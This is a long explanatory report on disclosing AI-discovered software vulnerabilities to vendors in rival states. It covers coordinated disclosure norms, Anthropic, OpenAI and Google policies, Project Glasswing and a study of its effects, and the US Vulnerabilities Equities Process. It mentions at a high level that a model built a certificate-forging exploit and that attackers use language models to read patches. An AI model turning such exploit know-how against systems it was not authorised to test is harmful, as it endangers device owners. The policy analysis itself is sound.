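# Sharing AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities with Vendors in Rival States

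## Software flaws, disclosure and the scale of AI discovery

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program or device that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Whoever finds one usually tells the vendor (the company or open-source project that maintains the product) and waits for a fix before disclosing it publicly. AI models now find thousands of vulnerabilities, some in products from countries that the finder's government treats as adversaries. An American lab's model may find one in a Chinese router or a Russian accounting package. The lab can then tell the vendor, its own government, both or neither, and laws and intelligence agencies on each side affect that choice. The United States and China are the main case, since American labs build the strongest models and Chinese factories make so much of the world's electronics.

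### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

wolfSSL is an open-source library, meaning freely available code that programmers build into their own products, and it handles encryption in billions of devices. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, ran a model called Claude Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects and found a vulnerability in wolfSSL. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model also built an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. An attacker could use this one to forge the certificates used to check that a website really belongs to a bank. Until wolfSSL's developers learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know of and so has not fixed. The developers have since issued a patch, which is changed code that removes the flaw.

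Security professionals call a flaw that has been disclosed and patched an n-day. N-days remain dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find where the mistake was. They can then develop an exploit and use it on any machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

AI may be speeding this up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined 20 months of data. It suggests that attackers may now find it easier to have language models compare product versions and read patches than to hunt for new zero-days, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. This is conjecture, since attackers work in private, but the timing of attacks fits it.

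An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands on it without logging in. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure and five more groups within seven. The attackers stole data and installed hidden programs that mine cryptocurrency.

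Attackers take longer than that to exploit most of the flaws they use, but the delay is shrinking. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives figures from the security company VulnCheck, which put the median time from publication to first exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Where somebody had published a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works), another firm, CrowdStrike, saw 88% of attacks begin within 48 hours of its release.

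### How coordinated disclosure works

The software industry uses coordinated vulnerability disclosure to give defenders a head start. The finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately, allows a fixed time for a fix and then publishes it.

Disclosure begins with a report, and a useful report takes work. At Anthropic, staff or an outside security firm first reproduce the flaw the model flagged and reassess its severity. They then check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the software's maintainers. Of 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. A lab that forwarded the model's findings without review would send maintainers a fair number of false or overrated reports.

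The vendor has to confirm the flaw for itself, and it may disagree with the report. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many other products, rejected 19 of 34 reports from an Anthropic scanner, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning that those who know of it agree to keep it private. The deadline stops a vendor from ignoring a report indefinitely, and the extra 45 days let users update before attackers have the details. The 90-day norm may not last. Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for high and critical flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal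 Security Issues* (2026).

At some point in this process, the flaw receives a CVE identifier, its number in the common international catalogue. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194. The product's vendor or a security research organisation typically assigns the number, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a running tally of the catalogue. Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0. The vendor then publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and the update that fixes them.

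A patch protects users only once they install it, and this last step is often the slowest. Since June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has required federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Households have no such deadline for updating their home routers, and may well not know that an update exists.

Some projects have started to skip the private stage for less severe flaws. On 26 October 2026 curl stopped taking confidential reports of low- or medium-severity flaws and now handles them as public posts on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its lead developer blamed a wave of submissions, many from researchers with AI tools, and hoped that more people would help if they could see the problems. Cornelißen adds that over 90% of curl's submissions in recent years were rated below high severity. These flaws now have no embargo, so a foreign intelligence service can read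 a report as soon as the maintainer can.

### Why the vendor's country matters

These steps are the same wherever the vendor is, but they rest on the assumption that a vendor who learns of a flaw will fix it and, until then, keep it from anyone who would use it. A rival-state vendor, one that operates from or answers to a country the finder's government treats as an adversary, may not be free to do that. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required vendors to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, well before most patches are ready. The finder's own government can also interfere, because its spies may want to use the unpatched flaw against the vendor's country.

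Withholding a flaw from a vendor in a rival state can harm the finder's side, mainly because many products are used outside the country that made them. The amount of harm depends on which of three kinds the product belongs to.

Products made in rival states share open-source code. The Linux kernel, the core of the most widely used open-source operating system, runs in American cloud servers and Chinese-made Android phones, and the billions of devices that use wolfSSL are spread across countries. Such a project is hard to assign to one country, because its maintainers may live in several and its patches are public as soon as they are released. An American lab therefore can't keep the fix from Chinese companies, but it can influence who learns about the flaw early.

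Some rival-made products, such as Hikvision's cameras and Xiaomi's phones, are sold across much of the world. Xiaomi's phones share most of their code with other Android phones, but both companies also write their own code, which in practice only they can patch. If an American lab finds a flaw in Hikvision's own code and doesn't report it, the cameras' American owners stay exposed along with the Chinese ones. If the lab reports it, the Chinese government may learn of a way into American homes and offices before a patch exists. Such flaws are fairly common. Greig names Totolink, a Chinese router brand, among a handful of vendors whose products account for many of 2026's disclosures.

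Some products made in a rival state are used almost only there, such as software for Chinese government offices and Russian ministries. Keeping quiet about a flaw in these products does almost no harm to the finder's own side, and reporting it mainly protects the rival. Reporting can still be worthwhile because the users may include hospitals and banks as well as armies, but the argument for it has to be based on something other than self-defence.

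A single product can fall into more than one of these categories. Kylin, the operating system that many Chinese state bodies use, and Astra Linux, its rough Russian counterpart, are both built on the Linux kernel. A flaw in the code that Kylin's developers wrote exposes mostly Chinese users, while a flaw in the kernel exposes Linux users everywhere. The finder therefore has to work out which code contains the flaw before it can tell who is exposed.

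AI models probably do not search the three kinds equally well. In April 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier and the researcher David Lie argued, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that language models do best on code resembling their training data, such as popular open-source projects and the major browsers. They expected Mythos to be weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and older embedded software, but warned that an attacker with expertise in one of those fields could make up for the weakness. If they are right, an American lab will find flaws mostly in shared open-source code and far fewer in the specialised software that a rival country keeps to itself. They reasoned from how models learn and gave no measurements, and the essay predates the stronger models that came later that year.

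### How much AI is finding

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defence. Within weeks, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000 because most of the flaws were still under embargo when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic says the hard part is now verifying and patching flaws, both of which are much slower than finding them.

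The public catalogue shows the same surge from another angle. VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE identifiers for 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the figure for the whole of 2025. A second tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the year before. Epoch AI's monthly counts show how steep the climb has been:

| Month | All new CVEs, 2025 | All new CVEs, 2026 | High or critical, 2025 | High or critical, 2026 |
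|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1,804 | 2,035 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1,770 | 2,561 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 1,667 | 5,421 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 1,718 | 8,492 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 1,245 | 7,995 |

CVEs have accumulated faster in 2026 than forecasters expected. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* gave a full-year estimate that seemed high at the time, but Epoch AI's running total passed it in September.

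Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the year's flaws with AI's help. That is hard to verify, because CVE records have no standard field for AI and far fewer flaws can be traced to it. VulnCheck attributes 442 of the year's identifiers, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. For the first half of 2026, it could link 1,061 flaws to AI from any source, roughly 3% of the records that Epoch AI counts for those months. Some of the growth also comes from GitHub and VulnCheck widening their cataloguing and filling in old records. However, cloud companies often repair AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting an identifier, so the records omit those flaws. AI is very likely the main cause of such a sudden rise, but VulnCheck's claim that AI helped find most of the flaws is an informed guess,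 and the company sells vulnerability data.

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, or 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. Google's analysts put it at 0.23% for flaws disclosed in the first eight months, probably because they and VulnCheck count different things as evidence of an attack. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws in VulnCheck's count, which is close to VulnCheck's rate for all flaws. If that rate holds while the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited will also double.

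In Google's September study, half of the flaws that analysts judged likely to be AI discoveries allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26% of other flaws. On Google's own risk scale, 58% of the AI-found flaws rated medium and 39% low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. About 3% of each group rated above medium, so the AI-found flaws were more likely to rate medium but no more likely to rate higher. Mascellino (2026) notes in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that the analysts also attribute much of the difference to researchers' tendency to point their agents at critical infrastructure.

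The same study found that attacks were increasing. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days accounted for a modest part of the growth, rising from 8 a month to 11, although August alone had 22. Google called the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator but did not call it a trend. That caution seems right because the best-documented example involves a single product.

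On the day a model finds a flaw, nobody can reliably say whether it will be among the one in a hundred or one in four hundred that attackers go on to use. For each flaw, the lab has to decide whom to tell, and in what order, while the flaw is still a zero-day and somebody else may be finding it too. Schneier on Security objected in April that a private company was making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure gets defended first. When the vendor is in a rival state, at least two governments will also want a say, which raises the question of who can prevent a disclosure.

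## What AI labs report, and which vendors they reach

When an AI lab's model first finds a flaw, the lab is often the only party that can report or withhold it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published rules for reporting flaws in other people's software, but none has published a rule for vendors in rival states. Outsiders can only infer how a lab would treat a Chinese or Russian vendor from clauses written for other purposes and from the limited public record of who has received reports.

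### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company itself discovers in open-source software. It also covers flaws the company discovers in closed-source software, where the owner keeps the code private, but only if Anthropic has "appropriate authorization" to study it. The policy doesn't cover flaws that customers find with Claude, so a consultant who uses Claude to find a flaw in a Chinese router decides alone whom to tell.

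Anthropic says that a human security researcher has generally confirmed a finding before the company reports it. It labels flaws found by AI as such and attaches a suggested patch if the model has produced one. Before sending a project a large batch of findings, it tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain.

Anthropic aims to tell the maintainer as soon as possible, which starts the disclosure deadline. Reports sent before 1 January 2027 get the usual 90 days, with a 45-day wait between a patch and the full technical details. For later reports, the deadline is 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, and the wait after a patch drops to 30 days. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained on VulnCheck's behalf that the older version of the policy contradicted itself, since Anthropic promised both to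 share details once a patch was out and to wait. The new version has the same apparent contradiction. Presumably a short notice comes out with the patch and the full account follows later.

A maintainer who is making progress can ask Anthropic to extend the deadline by 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic allows seven days and may add seven more. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator and publish on schedule. When one finding affects many projects, the company aims to notify the affected parties before publishing. Taken literally, this includes maintainers in China and Russia.

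The policy does not address governments, sanctions or a vendor's nationality, and it does not mention Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws that the US government launched in July 2026. Two provisions could still allow Anthropic to change its publication timing on national-security grounds. It may depart from its publication deadline for "a compelling security-related reason", and it may adjust deadlines because of events beyond its reasonable control, which could plausibly include a government order. Neither provision gives a stated ground for keeping a flaw from the vendor altogether. But Anthropic writes throughout about what it "aims" or "generally" tries to do, so it could decide not to notify a vendor without breaking a firm promise.

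### What this means for a Chinese company's firmware

Home routers from Tenda, a Chinese brand, run firmware (built-in software) that includes code Tenda wrote and keeps private. Anthropic's policy covers research on that code only with authorisation, which normally means permission from Tenda. Anthropic doesn't define "authorisation". It might accept a standing public invitation to test a product, such as a bug bounty (a scheme in which a vendor pays outsiders for valid reports), but it hasn't said so. A vendor's direct permission would most naturally come from a customer, and Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from becoming customers. So Anthropic probably isn't examining Tenda's private code, and it has no stated rule for a flaw it finds there by accident.

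A company that uses an open-source component can learn of a flaw in it when the patch comes out, whatever country the company is in. Home routers, for example, often include dnsmasq, a small program that gives the devices on a network their addresses. Anthropic has reported at least two flaws in dnsmasq, one of them high-severity. A company that builds dnsmasq into its routers must then work the patch into its own firmware, and the wait before Anthropic publishes technical details gives it some time to do so.

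Western companies that use Chinese hardware may find more flaws in private Chinese code than the labs do. ChinaTalk's *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* raises the possibility of vendors using Mythos-class models to examine foreign-made battery systems and other smart power devices producer by producer, as an alternative to a ban on all Chinese-made products. A vendor that did this would collect zero-days in Chinese firmware, and Anthropic's disclosure policy would not govern what it did with them.

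### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI covers more software than Anthropic but commits to less. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies to both commercial and open-source products, without requiring authorisation, and includes flaws that OpenAI's staff find while using third-party software. It therefore covers Tenda's private code. A security engineer reviews every AI-found flaw before OpenAI reports it. The company sets no fixed deadlines and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent.

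One clause in OpenAI's policy gives it considerable discretion with vendors in rival states. Without the vendor's consent, OpenAI may in "certain circumstances" inform national computer emergency teams, CISA or similar bodies abroad "in addition to, or instead of," the vendor. Under this clause, it could give CISA the details of a flaw in a Hikvision camera without telling Hikvision. OpenAI doesn't define the circumstances, but they are probably similar to its listed grounds for going public, which are that the vendor is unreachable or unlikely to take appropriate action, the law requires disclosure, or the public interest depends on it. OpenAI seems to have had unresponsive vendors in mind, and it is unclear whether the list also covers a responsive vendor whose government demands a copy of every report.

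Google's practice is easier to check. Its Project Zero team, which looks for zero-days in widely used products, gives vendors the usual 90 days to fix a flaw. If they fix it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also publish the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of each report. Big Sleep, an AI bug-hunting project that the team runs with Google DeepMind, joined the trial. A foreign intelligence service could learn from such a listing that a product has an unfixed flaw, but not where to look for it.

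It also lets outsiders see which vendors are notified. Neither Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025) nor its *Reporting Transparency* (2026), which runs to 3 November, lists a vendor based in China or Russia. The closest case is Imagination, the British designer of PowerVR graphics chips, which an investment firm with Chinese state backing bought in 2017. Project Zero sent Imagination four reports in 2026, and the company fixed all four flaws in 84 to 101 days.

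No lab is publicly known to have sent an AI-found flaw to a vendor based in China or Russia. This is only weak evidence that the labs avoid such vendors. Project Zero studies a few targets in depth, and about three quarters of its reports still within their deadline in early November had gone to Apple. Anthropic names a project only once the disclosure period has ended, so most of its recipients remain secret and some may well be Chinese. The projects it has named are mostly international ones such as FreeBSD, LibreOffice and PostgreSQL. They also include nginx, a web server that a Russian programmer created and the American company F5 now owns, which shows how hard it would be to sort the list by country.

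### Anthropic's backlog and the dispute over fixes

Most vendors who haven't heard about a flaw are waiting for a mundane reason, limited capacity. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 of them real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those, which it attributes to limited capacity. The other 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for raw findings, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. Sending these reports seems inconsistent with the policy's statement on human review, even though that statement is qualified with "generally".

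A queue this long makes it very hard to detect whether a lab is withholding flaws from particular vendors. Anthropic publishes a ledger that first lists each finding as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, so that readers can later check the published details against it. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. If the company decided never to tell a vendor about a flaw, that flaw would be one of some 30,000 candidates without an entry.

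A week after the November update, VulnCheck announced that only 217 findings had been fixed. It had counted the entries marked fixed in the ledger, which then had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every patch the company knows of. The figures seem to differ mainly because a ledger entry stays sealed until its disclosure window closes, so a flaw that a project patched last week counts on the dashboard but does not yet show as fixed in the ledger. In September, likewise, the dashboard had 421 patches and the ledger 202. Poor record-keeping may also explain some of the gap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, suspected this and found that Anthropic's own lists disagreed on the number of CVE identifiers.

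VulnCheck compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which makes the programme look worse than it is, because maintainers have never seen most of those candidate flaws. They have patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against the dashboard and found it partly sound and partly a misreading. Cornelißen also points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. There may be many such fixes, since Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

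VulnCheck's claims about severity and delay are better supported. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms have agreed with Claude more often, giving the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings, but they upheld only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings. Garrity also found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had probably found them first. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace up to then.

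According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total number of vulnerabilities reported fell between October and November because many findings turned out to duplicate others that Anthropic had found, so some maintainers had presumably received the same bug twice.

### Who could join Project Glasswing

A lab can also help vendors by letting them use its models to search their own code, and Anthropic does have a nationality rule for this kind of help. It doesn't offer its services in China or Russia. In September 2025, seven months before Glasswing began, it extended the ban to companies majority-owned from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky therefore could not have joined Glasswing.

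Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes who got access to the model. The twelve launch partners all have their headquarters in the United States. They were Anthropic itself; the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The partners could use the model on their own software and on open-source software. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access at the launch, and IBM announced that it had joined in May.

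In June Anthropic admitted roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, as *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) also reported. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reported that by October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with a second access programme into three tiers. The ownership ban applies to all of Anthropic's models, so expanding Glasswing does not by itself give Chinese firms access. They benefit indirectly when a member such as the Linux Foundation fixes code they also use.

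At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. Anthropic said the partners had wanted this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms, and Quartz reported that partners may now share findings, tools and code at their own discretion with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public.

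The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that partners must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which means giving the vendor time to patch. The published accounts of the new terms mention no exception for Chinese or Russian recipients. Anthropic's terms would apparently allow a partner that found a flaw in a Chinese supplier's component to tell the supplier, though export law might restrict this.

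### What access did for the firms that had it

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used the ownership ban as a natural experiment. The data are all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk compared the 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that had at least one recorded flaw in that period. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over two fifths of the Chinese group's flaws in the main study window, October 2025 to September 2026.

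The method is called difference-in-differences. Mosk measured how much each group's disclosures grew after the launch and attributed the difference in growth to access. For each firm and month, the equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

where N is the number of flaws published in the firm's products that month. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft's having far more software than Tenda. The month effect absorbs anything that raised everybody's numbers at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise, so β captures the extra proportional growth at firms with the model. The result is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

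Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120% in monthly disclosures. That is about 36 more a month for a Glasswing firm, which had averaged 29 before the launch. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and those that an attacker can use over a network without a password roughly doubled. Flaws such as missing permission checks rose about as much as the memory errors that AI finds most easily.

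The Glasswing firms do not appear to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32.

They also kept up with fixing flaws, at least as far as outsiders can see. Mosk looked at flaws reported to vendors through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on researchers' findings, and could rule out a slowdown in fixes of more than about 13%. But this data covers only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, compared with an estimated 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, so a backlog of undisclosed flaws may have built up.

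Mosk reran the comparison in several ways. Converted from logarithms into approximate percentages, the results are:

| Version of the test | Change in disclosures with access |
|---|---|
| Main comparison, 267 Chinese firms | +119% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk names | about +90% |
| Without Anthropic among the Glasswing firms | +137% |
| With a separate growth trend for Glasswing firms | +99% |
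| With a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 | +63% |
| Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% |
| With a pretend launch one year earlier | −3% |

The increase stays between about 100% and 140% whichever Glasswing firm is left out, so no single company accounts for it. A test using a pretend launch found no effect, as it should.

One of the two smallest increases accounts for Chinese firms' lack of access to any Claude model, including Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the public from February. When Mosk made this adjustment, the effect of Mythos itself fell by nearly half, so some of the gap comes from the general ban on Chinese customers. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March. The other increase comes from the comparison with large non-Chinese firms. It is smaller partly because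 the comparison stops in May, when the effect was still growing and those firms could not yet have joined the June expansion. The estimates probably have the direction of the advantage right, but its size is uncertain.

Chinese firms had weaker AI tools of their own. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4. Mosk's estimate therefore measures the value of a better tool over a worse one. It could be too high if China had made its firms publish less around April, but Mosk found no sign of that. The study provides very little evidence about Russia. Adding nine Russian firms brought in only ten flaws and did not change the result.

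The evidence on attackers is less clear. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to Chinese firms, that share then fell by about two thirds, and the share that attackers were already using on the day of publication fell by about 70%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably. The shares fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers weren't using.

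There is not enough evidence to conclude that Mythos is already finding zero-days before attackers do. The zero-days attackers used between April and September were mostly developed before the launch, and the Glasswing firms together have only about four such cases a month. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive, and the counts could hide a moderate change in either direction. Detection is also much slower for Chinese products. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese firm's flaw comes a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for a Glasswing firm's. The study's short windows included only eight exploited Chinese flaws for comparison.

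The launch also shifted human researchers toward other vendors' code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code stayed in the market but reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, when the firms' own teams were searching it with Mythos. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese vendors' code. They also reported more in Chinese code, though few researchers account for that result. Part of the decline in Glasswing code may have started before the launch, since the number of flaws they found there was already falling slowly during 2025.

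All of this concerns published flaws. Nobody can observe how many flaws remain in the code, and a vendor's release of a patch does not show that customers installed it.

### Access to the tool and notice of a flaw

Mosk measured the effects of giving a firm access to Mythos, which differ from the effects of sending it a report. A firm with Mythos can search its private code, learn of its flaws before anyone else and fix them without involving a foreign lab or government. A firm that relies on notice hears only about flaws that somebody else looked for and decided to pass on. The risks to the finder's side also differ. Access would give Tenda a model that can also find and exploit flaws in American products, whereas a report would give it knowledge of one flaw in its own router.

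The 120% gap therefore does not measure what Chinese vendors lose when American labs don't notify them, because the study has no data on which vendors received reports from a lab. If American labs had reported many flaws to Chinese vendors after April, and the vendors had published the fixes, the Chinese totals would have risen and the gap would have been smaller. A lab could support the ban on Chinese customers and still report every flaw it finds in a Chinese product.

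Chinese vendors also hear about flaws from people who have no special access. Independent researchers were credited with finding an average of 113 flaws a month in Chinese products in the six months before the launch, and 142 a month in the six months after. Some of these researchers presumably live in China. The monthly count was already rising before April, so Glasswing may not have contributed to the increase. Still, Chinese vendors that are shut out of Mythos, and perhaps never contacted by an American lab, get outside help, which amounts to more than a hundred reports a month across their industry.

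## How the US government decides to disclose or keep a flaw

American intelligence agencies find zero-days too, and unlike an AI lab, they may want to use one against a foreign target. If they report the flaw to the vendor, the patch will stop them from using it, but if they keep it secret, criminals or foreign spies may find it and use it against Americans. The US government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means what each agency stands to gain or lose.

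The process binds federal agencies, not companies, but a flaw that a lab finds can still enter it. Officials say the process favours disclosure. That is probably true of products that Americans use, and much less true of products used mostly in China or Russia.

### From NSA practice to a public charter

For much of the Cold War, the US government rarely had to choose between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) explains that the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so American spies could break it without exposing American companies. With the internet, networks everywhere came to use similar products. In the early 2000s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, judged for itself whether the benefit of disclosing a flaw outweighed the intelligence it would lose, and its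 director made the final decision.

President George W. Bush ordered a joint plan for offensive cyber capabilities in 2008, and the plan's drafters recommended a process that would include other agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, turned this recommendation into a classified policy in 2010. The Department of Homeland Security and other defensive agencies joined a review board, but the NSA still ran the process.

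In practice the agencies ignored most of it until 2014. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said that during those years the NSA reviewed the flaws it held internally but did not bring them to the National Security Council, where the White House settles disputes between agencies.

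Obama revived the process in January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance. A review panel had advised that the government should normally get zero-days patched quickly and use them only rarely and briefly. The public learned of the change that April because of Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by much of the web. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and exploited it. The White House and ODNI denied this, and Daniel published nine questions that officials ask before keeping a flaw. Daniel also took over as chair of the review board.

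In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. Some used zero-days in security products from the American companies Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, concluded that the NSA should have told the vendors, but noted that the tools dated from 2013, before the White House took control of disclosure decisions. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread around the world using another leaked NSA exploit. That November the White House published its rules, except for a classified annex, as the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), known as the VEP charter.

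### How a flaw moves through the process

The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge of newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities". Any flaw the government has discovered since 16 February 2010, when the first policy took effect, counts as newly discovered. A flaw counts as publicly known if the vendor knows about it or information about it is in the public domain. The process does not cover badly configured equipment or products deliberately designed without security features.

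An agency that decides a flaw meets both conditions must submit it to the VEP secretariat as soon as practicable. The submission describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends whether to disclose or keep the flaw. The NSA runs the secretariat, so one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a flaw also handles the administrative work. A White House official directs the process.

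The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, technical experts from the agencies concerned meet within seven business days to look for a compromise. If they don't reach one, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can meet sooner in an emergency.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board:

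- the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense
- the CIA
- ODNI
- the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget

The Justice Department's representatives include officials from the FBI, and the Defense Department's include officials from the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The members try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they decide by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council, so the president's senior advisers, and ultimately the president, can settle the matter.

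If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. It is also supposed to check that the vendor acts urgently enough. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year until it discloses the flaw or somebody else makes it public. Evidence that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw triggers a new decision within one business day.

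Even without an appeal, a contested case that just misses a monthly meeting could take around eight weeks from submission to notice. Anthropic's planned deadline for serious flaws is 30 days, so a lab that had found the same flaw independently might be ready to publish it while the board was still debating.

The board can also choose something between full disclosure and silence. Zero Day notes that it can limit how agencies use a flaw, inform only selected organisations, or tell the vendor by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. These options could matter a great deal when the vendor is in a rival state. For example, the board could warn American owners of Hikvision cameras to take them off the internet without telling Hikvision why. It could presumably also report the flaw to Hikvision through an intermediary, so that neither the company nor the Chinese government learned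 which agency had found it.

### Where people use the product, and who makes it

Daniel's first question in 2014 was how much the core of the internet, American infrastructure, the US economy and national security systems depend on the vulnerable product. The next three covered the risk of leaving the flaw unpatched, the harm an adversary could do with it, and whether the US would notice somebody else exploiting it. Officials also asked how badly they needed the intelligence, whether they could get it another way, and whether they could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. Finally, they asked how likely others were to find the flaw and whether anyone could patch it.

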